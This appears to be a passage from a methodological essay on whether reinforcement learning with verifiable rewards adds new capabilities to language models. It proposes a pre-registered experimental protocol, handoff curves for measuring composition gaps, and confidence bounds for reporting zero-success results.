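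When Sun and colleagues trained a model on PREPEND, a harder Manufactoria family, the graded reward rose a little and then stalled, and the model never wrote a fully correct program. They treat this as a limit of the training recipe and conclude that RL sometimes sharpens and sometimes discovers, depending on the set-up. That is a fair reading of their results, but it means no failure could count as evidence against the general claim.

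Supporters of the expansion view can make it refutable by naming a starting model, a family of problems, a training recipe and a number of training steps. Those who measure capability at large $k$ should then accept that their prediction failed if the trained model solves no more of the previously unsolved problems than a second set of samples from the starting model does. They should choose the recipe themselves, so that they cannot later blame the result on a poor one.

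People who equate capability with reliability need a different test, since almost any successful RL run raises single-attempt accuracy. They could treat their claim that RL adds capability as refuted if one fixed prompt, or a sampler that uses no answer key, brings the base model to the same accuracy with similar compute. By this test, the claim fails for Olmo-3-7B on MATH-500, where a two-token cue did as well as RL. It would also fail if most of the gain disappeared under a better answer extractor, as it did in Lyu's multiple-choice tests.

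Those who count new combinations as capabilities could compare RL on combinations with an equal amount of extra training on the parts. If both gave the same accuracy on unseen combinations, the model would not have needed to learn how to combine the parts.

Many people in the dispute care most about how often ordinary RLVR expands what models can do. DELTA's success and PREPEND's failure cannot show how often this happens, because the researchers chose both families for particular purposes. Estimating the frequency would require a sample of models and tasks chosen before anyone knew the results.

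### A protocol to fix before training

Qu's rule of fixing choices before seeing the results can cover the whole experiment, not just the baseline. Researchers should settle the following in advance:

- Which version of the claim the experiment tests, for which checkpoint and recipe. The recipe includes any graded rewards or teacher solutions.
- The sampling budget $k$, which should be at least the number of answers that training will draw for each problem, and the number of training steps. If the DELTA researchers had stopped after 400 steps of pass-or-fail training, they would have reported a failure.
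- The decoding settings, prompt and verifier, to the standard that a fair baseline requires. For code, the verifier includes the test cases.
- A validity check, in which readers who don't know which model wrote a solution judge a random sample of the successes. The report should give the share that reached the right answer by invalid reasoning.
- A breakdown of each solution into parts, made without looking at the trained model's answers. Where several breakdowns are valid, the researchers should test them all.
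- A transfer set of held-out problems with no base-model successes, and a second set of base-model samples on the same problems. Some should need a different kind of solution, not just a longer one.
- The number of training runs with different random seeds, and the size of gain that both sides will accept as a refutation.

For the breakdown into parts, Qu suggests a handoff curve, which plots the probability $H(t)$ that the base model finishes correctly when given the first $t$ steps of a verified solution. The composition gap is $H(t) - H(0)$. If a model finishes 80% of solutions after receiving the first step but none without it, the main difficulty is finding that step. Training that removes this difficulty has taught the model to find the first step, which is a more specific skill than "reasoning".

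#### Reporting a zero

A result of no successes in $n$ samples should never appear as a success rate of zero. If the true rate is $p$ and the samples are independent, the chance of seeing no successes is $(1-p)^n$. Setting this equal to 5% gives the upper limit at 95% confidence:

$$p = 1 - 0.05^{1/n} \approx \frac{3}{n}$$

The right way to report the result is therefore "0 of 256, so $p$ is below about 1.2%". With 1,024 samples the limit is about 0.3%, and with 10,000 it is 0.03%.

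The limit applies to one problem chosen in advance. If a model had a 1.2% success rate on each of 500 benchmark problems, it would fail all 256 samples on about 25 of them. Researchers can bound all 500 success rates at once with 95% confidence by replacing the 3 with about 9.2, which raises the limit at 256 samples to 3.5%.

Failed training runs need the same treatment, but with the exact formula because there are few runs. If three runs all fail to expand what a model can solve, the recipe could still work up to 63% of the time. Ten failures would lower that limit to 26%.
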